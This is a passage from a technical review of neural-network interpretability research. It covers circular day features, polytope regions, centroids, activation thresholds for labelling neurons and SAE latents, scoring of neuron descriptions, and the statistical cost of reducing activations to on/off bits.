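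They then intervened in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by about a minute. A change of the same size outside the plane, along the direction separating late times from early ones, moved the prediction by one to two hours.

Uncertainty between days did not fill the gaps between their rays either. For sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations stayed near one day's ray and moved towards the centre as the uncertainty grew. This fits the idea that each day has its own ray and that intensity scales the activation along it. In ordinary web text, activations for one day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from context that shifted the activations for all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted that shared shift,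 seven clusters remained.

An earlier study found that moving activations smoothly around the circle changed the output smoothly. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the study intervening near the end of the network. When they intervened at layer 2, behaviour changed little near each day's position on the circle and quickly between days.

The evidence favours seven separate states for the days, but this may not hold for other circles and curves. Days are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. Their result also shows a limit of the statistical test for irreducibility. Seven points on a circle don't split into independent parts, and no straight line passes through more than two of them, so they can pass the test as a two-dimensional feature even if nothing lies between them.

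Another test is whether the shape could have come from correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues distinguish *presence-coding* features, which mark whether a property is present, from *value-coding* features, which store a number such as a coordinate. They trained a network to give the relative position of pairs of US cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair appeared only once, so co-occurrence couldn't produce a map. A linear probe still recovered the coordinates of cities it was not trained on, with an average R² of 0.98. Keeping only the two coordinate directions gave 93% accuracy, compared with 98% for the full network, and removing them reduced accuracy to 22%. This test is harder to apply to language models, because nobody can remove the correlations from the text they learned from.

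How the network computes with the shape is further evidence. In the counting task, one rotation handles every line width, and treating the counts as unrelated directions would hide that. The evidence from calendar arithmetic is weaker. Gupta and colleagues cite *Arithmetic in the Wild*, a 2026 study of Llama, as evidence that a model can represent a cyclic concept on a circle without using the circle to compute.

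### Regions as the unit

The days in Llama behave like regions where small changes have little effect. In 2022, Black, Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture had already proposed regions as the basic unit for all features, an approach they called the *polytope lens*. Each ReLU neuron divides its input space into a side where it is on and a side where it is off. Together the neurons cut the space into polytopes, which are regions with flat boundaries. Within one polytope the same neurons are on, so the network acts as a single linear map plus a constant. A list of ones and zeros called the *spline code* records which neurons are on and so identifies the polytope.

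Take a layer with two inputs, a and b, and two neurons, ReLU(a) and ReLU(b − 1). The input (0.5, 0.5) gives (0.5, 0), with spline code 10, and the input (3, 3) gives (3, 2), with code 11. Although the inputs lie in the same direction, their outputs point in different directions. Scaling a feature in one layer can therefore change which features are present in the next. Black and colleagues argue that a direction has a stable meaning only within some range, and that the view of features as directions doesn't specify this range. They propose that a feature is a group of neighbouring polytopes that transform their inputs in similar ways. This definition should also avoid the problem of polysemantic directions, because a small enough region should have one meaning.

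The experiments gave mixed support. In the image network InceptionV1 and in GPT-2, most clusters of nearby activations had one recognisable meaning, and clustering the spline codes also gave meaningful groups. Activations from images of different classes were separated by more polytope boundaries, relative to the distance between them, than activations from images of the same class. This difference was small but significant, and became more robust in higher layers.

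Another prediction was that scaling up an activation would change the network's answer where polytope boundaries were dense. Black and colleagues instead found the dense boundaries when they scaled activations down, and the answer often changed at large magnitudes, where boundaries were sparse. Many directions also kept one meaning across polytopes, which supports the simpler view that features are directions.

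The polytope lens also has practical drawbacks. The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Clustering assigns each activation to one group, so it can't describe an input as a combination of features.

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) use both regions and directions in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*. They propose that features are directions among *centroids* instead of among activations. A centroid is a vector that summarises the network's behaviour around an input. It is the sum of the rows of the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. In the two-neuron example, the Jacobian for code 10 has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so the centroid is (1, 0). For code 11 the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the centroid is (1, 1). Transformers are not made of exactly linear pieces, so for them the centroid describes the local behaviour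 only approximately.

The aim is to avoid spurious features, properties that researchers can read from the activations but that don't influence the output. Walker and colleagues trained networks to classify pictures of clothing that they had coloured, varying how strongly the colour predicted the type of clothing. Linear probes could read the colour from the activations even when it was random and therefore useless for the task. Probes could read the colour from the centroids only to the extent that it was relevant to the task.

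Classifiers using SAE latents from an image model were more accurate on new images when the SAEs were trained on centroids rather than activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text transferred better to separating true from false statements when they used centroids. Computing centroids took only 10 to 15% longer than extracting activations.

Centroids can lose information, however. If a change in the activation raises one output and lowers another by the same amount, the two effects cancel when the rows are added. The hypothesis also defines a feature partly by how the network uses it, so a centroid probe may miss a property that the network stores but doesn't use. This helps in explaining an output but makes it harder to find out what information a layer contains.

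## Choosing the threshold at which a unit counts as active

A description such as "responds to Arabic script" treats a unit as either on or off, but a unit's activation is a number. Researchers who label a unit must choose the value that separates on from off, and a different choice can lead to a different description. A mild example is the latent for Arabic script, which matched Arabic more closely when only its strong activations counted. SAEs also contain thresholds, because the switching rule determines which latents are on before anyone examines them.

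### Paintings, horses and the colour brown

Network Dissection, a method for labelling the neurons of image classifiers, uses explicit thresholds. A neuron in these networks applies the same weights at every position in an image, so it outputs a map of activations instead of one number. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) labelled each neuron in four steps.

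1. They ran the network on images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels.
2. They found the value that the neuron's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all images.
3. They enlarged each map to the size of its image and marked the pixels above that value. The marked pixels are the neuron's mask.
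4. For each concept they computed the intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both the mask and the concept divided by the number in at least one of them. The concept with the highest IoU became the label if its IoU exceeded 0.04.

Varying the 0.5% threshold changed the labels neurons received. At 0.5%, one neuron looked selective for paintings and another for horses. At looser thresholds, the best label for both was the colour brown. Across a whole layer, looser thresholds also gave more neurons general labels such as colours and textures. Thresholds tighter than 0.5% yielded fewer objects.

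This happens largely because IoU tends to be higher for concepts that cover about as much area as the mask. Suppose paintings cover 1% of all pixels and brown covers 10%. If a mask covers 0.5% of pixels, all of them brown and three fifths of them in paintings, its IoU is 0.3/(0.5 + 1 − 0.3) = 0.25 with paintings and 0.5/10 = 0.05 with brown. Suppose a looser threshold then expands the mask to 4% of pixels, with 0.8 points on paintings and 3.5 on brown. The IoU is now 0.8/(4 + 1 − 0.8) = 0.19 with paintings and 3.5/(4 + 10 − 3.5) = 0.33 with brown, so the label changes from paintings to brown. The threshold also rules out some labels in advance. A mask of 0.5% can't reach an IoU of 0.04 with any concept that covers more than 12.5% of pixels, whatever the neuron responds to.

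Zhou and colleagues chose the tight threshold to reveal selectivity for specific concepts. This is a reasonable aim, but "brown" isn't wrong, because the neuron also responds to brown things, though less strongly than to paintings, and later layers receive these weaker activations too.

The 0.04 threshold matters less, because although changing it changes how many neurons get a label, Zhou and colleagues found that the ranking of networks by number of labelled neurons stayed stable. With the thresholds fixed, they also rotated a layer's 256 activations at random, which preserves all the information but mixes the neurons, and the number of distinct concepts that matched a neuron fell by 80%. Fixed thresholds can therefore be used to compare sets of units, even if any one unit's label depends on the thresholds chosen.

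### Labelling every range of activation

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each neuron's nonzero activations into five ranges instead of using a single threshold. They set the ranges with a clustering algorithm, which groups nearby values. For each range, they searched for labels that combined up to three concepts with "and", "or" and "and not", and kept the label with the highest IoU they found.

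La Rosa and colleagues ran their main test on the last layer of ResNet18, an image classifier. In the lowest activation range, the labels were mostly strings of colours such as "black or blue or grey", and the same few labels recurred for many neurons. Untrained networks produced these labels in every range, so the researchers treat them as the method's default for random activations and call a range with such a label unspecialised.

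| Range of activation | Unspecialised neurons | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 93% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1% | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0% | 0.10 |
| 5 (highest) | 0% | 0.09 |

The least informative labels have the highest IoU, probably because both the lowest range and the common colours cover large areas. IoU therefore can't be used to choose between thresholds, although it can rank labels at a single threshold.

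In a layer without a ReLU, where activations can be negative, unspecialised labels appeared mainly in the middle range of activations, where 95% of neurons had one. The uninformative activations are thus those near zero, and strongly negative activations can be as specific as strongly positive ones. A method that looks only at the top 0.5% of activations would miss the strongly negative ones.

Between these extremes, the label often changes gradually. One neuron responded to streets in increasingly specific contexts as its activation rose, but another had unrelated labels in different activation ranges, including windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues also found that the mix of label categories changes as the range widens, and that the change depends on whether the range is widened from the lowest or the highest activations.

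The share of neurons classed as polysemantic also depends on the range of activations considered. An earlier study classed 31% of neurons as polysemantic using only the highest activations, while La Rosa and colleagues classed about 85% that way using all five ranges. They made these judgements by hand on 128 neurons and warn that the figures are only indicative. Part of the increase comes from the way of counting, since a neuron with five labels has more chances to be classed as polysemantic than a neuron with one.

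### Specificity and sensitivity

Two quantities describe how well an on/off unit matches a concept. Anthropic's interpretability team defines *specificity* as the probability that the concept is present when the unit is on, and *sensitivity* as the probability that the unit is on when the concept is present. Raising the threshold usually increases specificity, because only the strongest activations remain. It can never increase sensitivity, because the unit is then on for fewer inputs.

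Templeton and colleagues measured specificity for four latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, which they interpreted as the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They drew about 1,000 activations of each latent at varying strengths and asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well the text fitted the interpretation, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean fit). Strong activations were all highly consistent with the interpretation, and the ratings fell as the activations weakened. The Golden Gate Bridge latent was weakly active on other bridges and monuments, and the transit latent was weakly active on mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use.

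Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak activations. Activation strength may represent the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how central an example is. The SAE may have separated the features badly, or interference between overlapping directions may have activated the latent. The description may also be slightly wrong, which would show most clearly at low activations. The best threshold depends on which explanation is right. Raising the threshold removes errors if weak activations are interference, but it removes information if they represent confidence. Templeton and colleagues report that rounding small activations down to zero can improve specificity without much effect on the reconstruction. This fits the interference explanation, though activations this small would have little effect on the reconstruction whatever their cause.

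Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires a fair sample of text about the concept, including text where the latent is off. Two months later, Anthropic's team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of text, each 128 tokens long, from 0 to 10 for relevance to each of the four concepts. They kept the snippets rated 9 or 10 and counted a latent as on if it had any nonzero activation anywhere in the snippet. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to give a result. The other three latents were off in most of the relevant snippets. For example, the brain sciences latent was off throughout a passage on how nerve fibres fail to regrow across scars, which Claude had rated 10.

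The team counted any nonzero activation as active, so a higher threshold could not raise the sensitivity of the three latents. Counting only their strong activations makes them highly specific, but even less sensitive than measured. Other latents in the same dictionaries responded to more of the snippets, but often fitted the concept less well. The most sensitive one for brain sciences, for example, seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on human subjects. For tourist attractions, a latent for the history of such places was active in every snippet rated 9 or 10, but not in every snippet when the team lowered the required rating. Measured sensitivity therefore also depends on the rating required to count the concept as present.

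### Scores that can detect a wrong description

Specificity and sensitivity each miss one kind of mistake. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a unit that responds to pets. The unit is on for pictures of two dogs and a cat, and off for pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Description | Specificity | Sensitivity | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
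| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a unit responds to pets, the overly broad description "animal" scores as well as "pet" on specificity, and the overly narrow "dog" scores as well as "pet" on sensitivity. IoU penalises both mistakes. (Oikarinen and colleagues call specificity "recall" and sensitivity "precision", because they treat the description as a prediction of when the unit is on.) Asking people whether a unit's strongest examples fit a description measures only specificity, so a description that is too broad can get a perfect score.

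Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two sanity checks and applied them to 18 scores from earlier work and standard statistics. They start with a correct description and a list of the inputs it fits. The *missing labels test* randomly deletes about half of those inputs, which simulates a description that is too narrow. The *extra labels test* adds random inputs until the list is about twice as long, which simulates one that is too broad. A good score should fall in both cases. A score passes if it falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units, both real units and simulated ones that match a concept perfectly.

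Five scores passed:

- correlation between the unit's activations and the presence of the concept
- cosine similarity, which is the same calculation without first subtracting the averages
- AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold varies
- the F1 score, which combines precision and recall
- IoU, which always ranks descriptions in the same order as F1.

Specificity did not detect the extra labels in any of the real units. Most of the other failures involve rare units. If a unit is on for 0.1% of inputs, a description that fits nothing predicts its state correctly 99.9% of the time, so accuracy barely changes when a description is wrong. Every score except specificity passed the extra labels test for simulated units that were on for more than 10% of inputs, but SAE latents are usually on much less often.

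The way inputs are sampled can also make a good score unreliable. Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation passed the extra labels test when they sampled inputs evenly, but failed it when they drew half of the sample from the unit's strongest activations. With that many strong activations, correlation behaves more like specificity. Several well-known studies of language models used this kind of sampling, including those of Bricken and colleagues and of Templeton and colleagues.

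Scores such as IoU and F1 need a threshold, which Oikarinen and colleagues express as the fraction of a unit's activations that count as on. Rather than fix this fraction at a value such as 0.5%, they chose it using units with a known correct description, such as the final neurons of a classifier, each of which stands for one class. They set aside a random 5% of these units and chose, for each score, the fraction that best separated correct descriptions from incorrect ones. Then they measured performance on the other 95%. Correlation did best, with an average of 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), and IoU and F1 (0.81). Oikarinen and colleagues say the scores that use the full activation did better partly because it is hard to find one threshold that works for all units.

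This procedure only works when the correct labels are already known. They aren't known for hidden units and SAE latents, so the researcher has to assume that a threshold chosen on labelled units also suits these. Oikarinen and colleagues regard their checks as necessary but not sufficient. For example, cosine similarity passes both checks, but its value can change a lot if a constant is added to every activation.

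### Switching rules in sparse autoencoders

The four common switching rules set the threshold for a latent's score in different ways.

- ReLU puts the threshold at a score of 0. Training adjusts the constant in each score, so in effect it learns how large the weighted sum of the inputs must be to switch the latent on.
- TopK keeps the *k* highest scores for each token and sets the others to 0.
- BatchTopK applies the same idea to a group of tokens. With *n* tokens it keeps the *n* × *k* highest scores overall, so some tokens can have more latents on than others.
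- JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θ. A score above θ passes through unchanged, and any other score becomes 0.

The table applies these rules to two tokens and four latents. TopK and BatchTopK use *k* = 2, and the JumpReLU thresholds are 1, 1, 1.8 and 1.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 5, 2, 1.5, −1 | 1.2, 0.4, 0.2, −2 | |
| ReLU | 5, 2, 1.5, 0 | 1.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 3 |
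| TopK | 5, 2, 0, 0 | 1.2, 0.4, 0, 0 | 2 |
| BatchTopK | 5, 2, 1.5, 0 | 1.2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| JumpReLU | 5, 2, 0, 0 | 1.2, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 |

Under TopK, the third latent is off for token 1 with a score of 1.5, while the second latent is on for token 2 with a score of 0.4. So whether a latent is on depends on the other latents' scores as well as its own. With BatchTopK, it also depends on the other tokens in the group. Only ReLU and JumpReLU give each latent a fixed threshold, so that "on" means the same thing for every token.

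Unlike ReLU, JumpReLU can block interference without shrinking a feature's measured strength. Suppose a feature has strength 3, and interference from other features adds up to 0.5 when the feature is absent. A ReLU latent can block the interference by subtracting 0.5 from every score, but then it outputs 2.5 for the feature. Shi and colleagues describe this shrinkage as a drawback of suppressing interference with a nonlinear readout. A JumpReLU latent with θ = 0.5 blocks the same interference and still outputs 3.

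### How many latents should be on

The thresholds together determine L0. Researchers control L0 through *k* or the penalty λ, without knowing how many features are present in a typical token. Templeton and colleagues fixed λ at 5 because dictionaries with a low loss at that setting tended to have interpretable latents, but they wrote that they had little confidence this was the best choice.

The choice can change the directions of the latents as well as the number that switch on, by mixing features that tend to occur together. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with feature A along (1, 0) and feature B along (0, 1), and each feature has strength 1 when it is on. Among tokens where at least one feature is on, A alone, B alone and both together are equally common, so these tokens have an average of 4/3 active features. A TopK SAE with two latents, *k* = 1 and no constant vector must describe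 each of these tokens with a single latent.

If the SAE learns the true directions, it reconstructs tokens with one feature perfectly but misses one feature on tokens with both. The squared error on those tokens is 1, so the average error is 1/3. The SAE can do better by leaving the first latent on A and tilting the second from B towards A by an angle φ. The second latent then reconstructs the tokens with B alone, where the squared error is sin² φ, and the tokens with both features, where it is 1 − sin 2φ. The total is smallest when tan 2φ = 2, or φ ≈ 32°. The second latent then points along (0.53, 0.85), a mixture of A and B, and the average error falls from 1/3 to about 0.13.

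The tilt depends on how often the features occur together. If tokens with both features are *r* times as common as tokens with B alone, the best angle satisfies tan 2φ = 2*r*. Two independent features that are each on for 1% of tokens produce a tilt of only 0.6°.

When L0 is too high, wrong dictionaries can reconstruct the activations as well as the right one, so reconstruction error can't be used to identify the right one. With *k* = 2, the true directions reconstruct every token perfectly, but so do other pairs such as (1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 1), which use both latents on every token. If the SAE is limited to an average of 4/3 latents per token, which is possible with BatchTopK but not with TopK, only the true directions give an error of zero.

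This affects comparisons between SAEs because researchers often prefer the one with the higher explained variance at a given L0. In the example with *k* = 1, by that rule they would choose the mixed dictionary.

### Latents that are on for much of the text

SAE designers want each latent to be on rarely, but trained SAEs contain some latents that are on for 10% to 50% of tokens. These dense latents are hard to describe by listing where they are on. A latent that is on for 40% of tokens can't be specific to anything rare. For example, if Arabic script makes up 0.13% of tokens, the latent's specificity for Arabic is at most 0.13/40, or about 0.3%.

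Something in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, causes dense latents, so they are not just an accident of training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the subspace spanned by the directions of an SAE's dense latents from the model's activations, then trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents, the dense ones reappeared.

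Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Two such latents can represent one signed quantity, as in the earlier one-number layer. If the quantity is present in every token, knowing which latent is on reveals only the quantity's sign.

Sun and colleagues identified several kinds of dense latent. Some track position, such as the distance from the start of the sentence or paragraph. To find these, they ignored the latent's threshold and measured the activation along its direction, because they suspected that the direction carries the position even when the latent is off. Other dense latents affect how spread out the model's predictions for the next token are. In the last layers, some raise the probability of every token that starts with a particular letter. One of these was on for 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most began with "r". Describing that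 latent as "on" is useful because the property itself is common.

Another kind of pair is harder to label at any threshold. In the middle layers, some pairs seem to track whatever the current text is about. One pair's latents corresponded to facts about casinos and a search for a buyer in one document, and to healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one latent or the other and had a language model judge which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. The judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same document, and 53% to 80% when they came from other documents. The meaning of "on" therefore seems to depend on the document.

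Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect some of the rest are noisy sums of rarer features. The claim in their title that dense latents are features is therefore well supported for some kinds of latent but unresolved for the others.

### Latents that switch off when an adjective appears

If latents stand for properties, adding a compatible property to a description should switch on new latents and leave the old ones on. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents that are on for "shovel" should stay on for "yellow shovel". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this with 200 nouns in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. They gave a model prompts such as "This is a shovel.", recorded which latents were on at the noun, and then added up to five adjectives before it.

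Typically 20% to 60% of the noun's original latents switched off, and the share rose with the number of adjectives and often with layer depth. In a TopK SAE, some of this loss is unavoidable, since a new latent can switch on only if another switches off. But Bolik and colleagues found similar trends in other types of SAE and in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In a small artificial setting where they chose the features themselves, wide SAEs did keep the original latents on, so SAEs can do this in principle.

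In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been on in an earlier layer, usually at the noun itself. Bolik and colleagues also looked at the scores of these latents before the switching rule was applied. At the noun, around 80% had a score close to zero, and few had a strongly negative one. These latents therefore seem to turn off because their directions stop matching the activation, not because the model suppresses them.

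Bolik and colleagues considered two explanations and found neither sufficient. Interference from the adjective's directions seemed too weak to account for so many losses. The other explanation was absorption, in which a more specific latent replaces a general one. They expected fewer losses in SAEs designed to reduce absorption, but the trends were broadly the same. Some of the losses may also be correct behaviour. A latent that marks a noun directly after "a" should switch off when an adjective comes between them, and this would not be evidence of a change in how shovels are represented.

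Sets of active latents are an unreliable measure of how similar two inputs are. Bolik and colleagues grouped words such as "hawk" and "penguin" into categories by how many active latents they shared. The groups matched human categories slightly less well than groups based on the model's original activations. The overlap also failed to predict which members people consider typical of a category, although the original activations do poorly at that too.

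A latent that scores near zero once the adjective is added may have been barely on for the bare noun, so that a slight change took it below the threshold, or it may have been strongly on and then dropped sharply. The share of lost latents counts both cases the same way, so distinguishing them requires the magnitudes before and after the change.

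## What is lost when activations are reduced to on or off

To count lost latents, the shovel test binarises the activations, replacing each with 1 if it is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. If a latent's activations on three tokens are 0, 0.3 and 4, a threshold of 0 turns them into 0, 1 and 1, and the difference between 0.3 and 4 is lost. How much this matters depends on how widely the unit's activations vary in magnitude and on what the researcher wants to learn from the bits.

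### How much variance one bit keeps

R², the share of variance that an estimate reproduces, can measure the loss. The best estimate of an activation from its bit is the average activation above the threshold when the bit is 1 and the average below it when the bit is 0. The R² of this estimate equals the squared correlation between the activation and the bit.

Suppose an activation x follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Let t be the threshold, p the share of activations above it, and φ(t) the height of the bell curve at t.

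1. The bit is 1 with probability p, so its variance is p(1 − p).
2. Because x has mean 0, its covariance with the bit is the average of their product. The product is x above the threshold and 0 below it, so its average is the integral of xφ(x) from t to infinity, which is φ(t).
3. Squaring the covariance and dividing by the two variances gives R² = φ(t)²/(p(1 − p)).

| Share of activations above the threshold | R² |
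|---|---|
| 50% (a split at the median) | 64% |
| 16% (one standard deviation above the mean) | 44% |
| 5% | 22% |
| 0.5% | 4% |

A tight threshold loses most of the variation in a neuron's activations because most of it lies below the threshold. If the activations are normally distributed, Network Dissection's 0.5% threshold would discard 96% of the variance.

Statisticians have long warned against dichotomising, which means reducing a continuous measurement to two values. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated the loss for psychologists, who often split people into high and low scorers. The same calculation applies to any outcome linearly related to the score. If the score explains 16% of the variance in an outcome, splitting it at the median reduces this to 10%, and splitting it 1.5 standard deviations above the mean reduces it to 4%. Cohen also expressed the loss as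 a smaller sample size. With 80 people and a true correlation of 0.3, a standard test detects the correlation 78% of the time using the original scores, but 57% of the time after a median split. The original scores would reach 57% with only 50 people.

SAE latents are not normally distributed, because they are exactly 0 on most tokens. Suppose a unit is on for a share p of tokens, with mean m and standard deviation cm when it is on. The ratio c then describes how much the magnitude varies. The activation's variance is pm²(1 + c² − p) and its covariance with the bit is p(1 − p)m, so

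R² = (1 − p)/(1 + c² − p).

For a unit that is on for 1% of tokens, this gives:

| c | R² |
|---|---|
| 0 (always the same magnitude) | 100% |
| 0.25 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 20% |

If a rare unit is exactly 0 when it is off, the R² of its on/off description is close to 1/(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of its nonzero activations divided by their mean. The loss therefore depends mainly on how much the nonzero activations vary, and very little on how rare the unit is.

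Setting the threshold above 0, so that the bit is on only for stronger activations, can preserve more variance. If the nonzero activations follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are the most common, c is 1 and a threshold of 0 keeps 50% of the variance. Raising the threshold to the mean of the nonzero activations turns 63% of them off but keeps 73% of the variance.

These formulas cover only information that a linear readout can use. If a later neuron produces the same output whenever a unit exceeds a threshold by any amount, recording only whether the unit exceeds that threshold loses nothing the neuron needs. Cohen allowed for such step-like relationships but thought them uncommon in the behavioural sciences. If networks encode a feature's intensity by scaling its representation, the magnitude also matters to later layers.

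### How an irrelevant unit gains weight

Binarising several units at once can make a unit with no effect on the output look important. Suppose two normally distributed activations, A and B, have a correlation of 0.6, and the output equals A. A linear regression, which finds the weights that best estimate the output from the units, should give A all the weight. The table lists the fitted weights when all the variables have variance 1.

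| Activations split at the median | Weight on A | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| A only | 0.66 | 0.28 |

When A and B are both split into bits, the output has a correlation of 0.80 with A's bit and 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.48 with B's. The correlation between the two bits is 0.41. The weight on B's bit is then (0.48 − 0.80 × 0.41)/(1 − 0.41²) = 0.18. B's bit gets this weight because, among the inputs where A's bit is 1, those with a high B tend to have a higher A. B's bit therefore carries information about A's magnitude that A's bit doesn't.

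Vargha, Rudas and colleagues (1996), in *Dichotomization, Partial Correlation, and Conditional Independence*, explained why splitting only A is worst. B then keeps all its information about A, while the regression can adjust only for A's bit. They also corrected an older rule, which Cohen had repeated, for the correlation between two variables after median splits of both. The correct value is (2/π) arcsin r, where r is the original correlation, and it gives the 0.41 above. The old rule, 0.637r, gives nearly the same result for correlations below 0.5, but for two identical variables it gives 0.637 instead of 1.

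A false effect of this kind can pass a significance test. In *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002) built a sample of 100 observations in which one predictor had a weight of 0.70 and the other had a weight of 0. After they split the predictors at their medians, the second had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.02). They also cite Maxwell and Delaney (1993), who showed that such errors come from bias rather than chance, so collecting more data doesn't remove them.

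Rare units can be misleading in the same way. Suppose that when latent A is on, its activation is 1 on half of the tokens and 3 on the other half. Latent B is on exactly when A's activation is 3, and the output again equals A's activation. A regression on the magnitudes puts all the weight on A. A regression on the bits fits the output perfectly as A + 2B, which makes B seem twice as important as A, although ablating B would change nothing. This could easily happen if A responds to bridges in general, and most strongly to one famous bridge that has its own latent.

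### Exact zeros and noise

MacCallum and colleagues reviewed researchers' reasons for dichotomising and accepted it in only two rare cases. One is when a separate statistical analysis has shown that the data contain two distinct groups with a clear dividing point between them. The other is a count with many exact zeros, such as cigarettes smoked per day, where a split at zero separates smokers from non-smokers. SAE latents resemble the cigarette counts because they are 0 on most tokens and vary on the rest. MacCallum and colleagues warn that splitting the cigarette counts still discards the differences among smokers, which correspond to c in the formula for rare units.

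*Breaking up is Hard to Do* (Streiner, 2002) accepts dichotomising for highly skewed variables and for nonlinear relationships. MacCallum and colleagues recommend transforming the variable or fitting a curve instead, because a split hides the shape of the relationship.

Another common defence of the median split is that a score may be too noisy to trust in detail but still good enough to separate high from low. MacCallum and colleagues tested this with simulated scores, each made of a true value plus random noise with the same variance for everyone. In one case, splitting the scores at the median added error, reducing their squared correlation with the true values from 0.80 to 0.51.

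This result depends on noise being equally harmful everywhere, which isn't true of interference between sparse features. Suppose a feature is present on 1% of tokens, always with strength 3, and every token has normally distributed interference with a standard deviation of 0.5. The raw activation along the feature's direction has an R² of 26% with the feature, because interference on the other 99% of tokens outweighs the feature's signal. A bit that turns on above 2 has an R² of 97%. A JumpReLU latent with the same threshold, which also keeps the magnitudes above it, reaches 95%.

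Almost all of the gain comes from setting the weak activations to 0. Reducing the remaining activations to on or off adds only two points, and only because this feature never varies in strength. Evidence that weak activations are interference therefore supports using a threshold, but it doesn't by itself support discarding the magnitudes above it.

### Autoencoders trained with on/off latents

Binarising an existing dictionary leaves its directions unchanged. Researchers can instead train a dictionary with every latent constrained to 0 or 1, which lets the directions adapt. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, trained such dictionaries because many SAE latents are interpretable only when strongly active. They suspected that the exact magnitudes of SAE latents carry uninterpretable information. For example, one latent in an ordinary SAE was active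 on Python documentation in the top 70% of its activation range, but on all kinds of text below that.

Their method modifies a TopK model. After the switching rule selects the *k* highest scores, the method sets every positive score among them to 1, so an active latent always contributes the same vector. This step function has a slope of 0 almost everywhere, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Quirke and colleagues therefore used the step function to compute the outputs and the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve to compute the gradients.

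The experiments mainly used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation vector. These transcoders also had a direct linear connection from input to output. Binary and continuous versions were trained on two small language models, SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-1.7B, with several values of *k* tried on the smaller one.

The binary transcoders reconstructed less well than the continuous ones. When Quirke and colleagues replaced the language model's original components with the transcoders, the binary ones increased next-token prediction error more.

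Quirke and colleagues measured interpretability with automated scoring, calculating an F1 score for each description. In one test, the scorer judged whether a latent was active on a highlighted token. On this test in SmolLM2-135M, the binary latents matched or beat the continuous ones in every layer and for every *k* when each latent counted equally. The binary latents often did worse when each latent was weighted by how often it was on.

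A few very active latents can reverse a comparison like this. Suppose 99 latents have a score of 0.9 and are each on for 0.1% of tokens, while one latent has a score of 0.5 and is on for half of them. The plain average is 0.90, but the average weighted by how often each latent is on is 0.57. In one layer of SmolLM2-135M, the most active binary latent was on for more than half of the tokens, while no continuous latent was on for more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues examined examples for one of these very active binary latents and found no common meaning.

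They suspect that training moved the information in weak activations into these latents, and that some polysemanticity can't be removed from neural activations. The variance formula suggests that some of the very active bits may instead be crude measurements of one quantity, rather than mixtures of many meanings. A single bit captures a normally distributed quantity best when it is on half of the time. It then keeps 64% of the variance, compared with 22% when it is on 5% of the time. A binary dictionary that has to represent a quantity present in every token would therefore benefit from latents that are on for about half of the text. Some dense latents in ordinary SAEs track such quantities, including position.

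The results for the larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, also weaken the general conclusion. Its binary latents scored higher even with weighting, at 0.80 against 0.66 on the test with highlighted tokens and 0.70 against 0.67 on whole sequences. However, these results come from a single training run, while those for the smaller model are averages over three.

High scores could also hide failures. One binary latent, described as responding to "search" and related words, had perfect scores. But in the same passages that activated it, Quirke and colleagues found several uses of such words where it was off. These misses didn't lower its scores because the test's inactive examples were random text, which rarely mentions searching. Binarising doesn't fix this low sensitivity.

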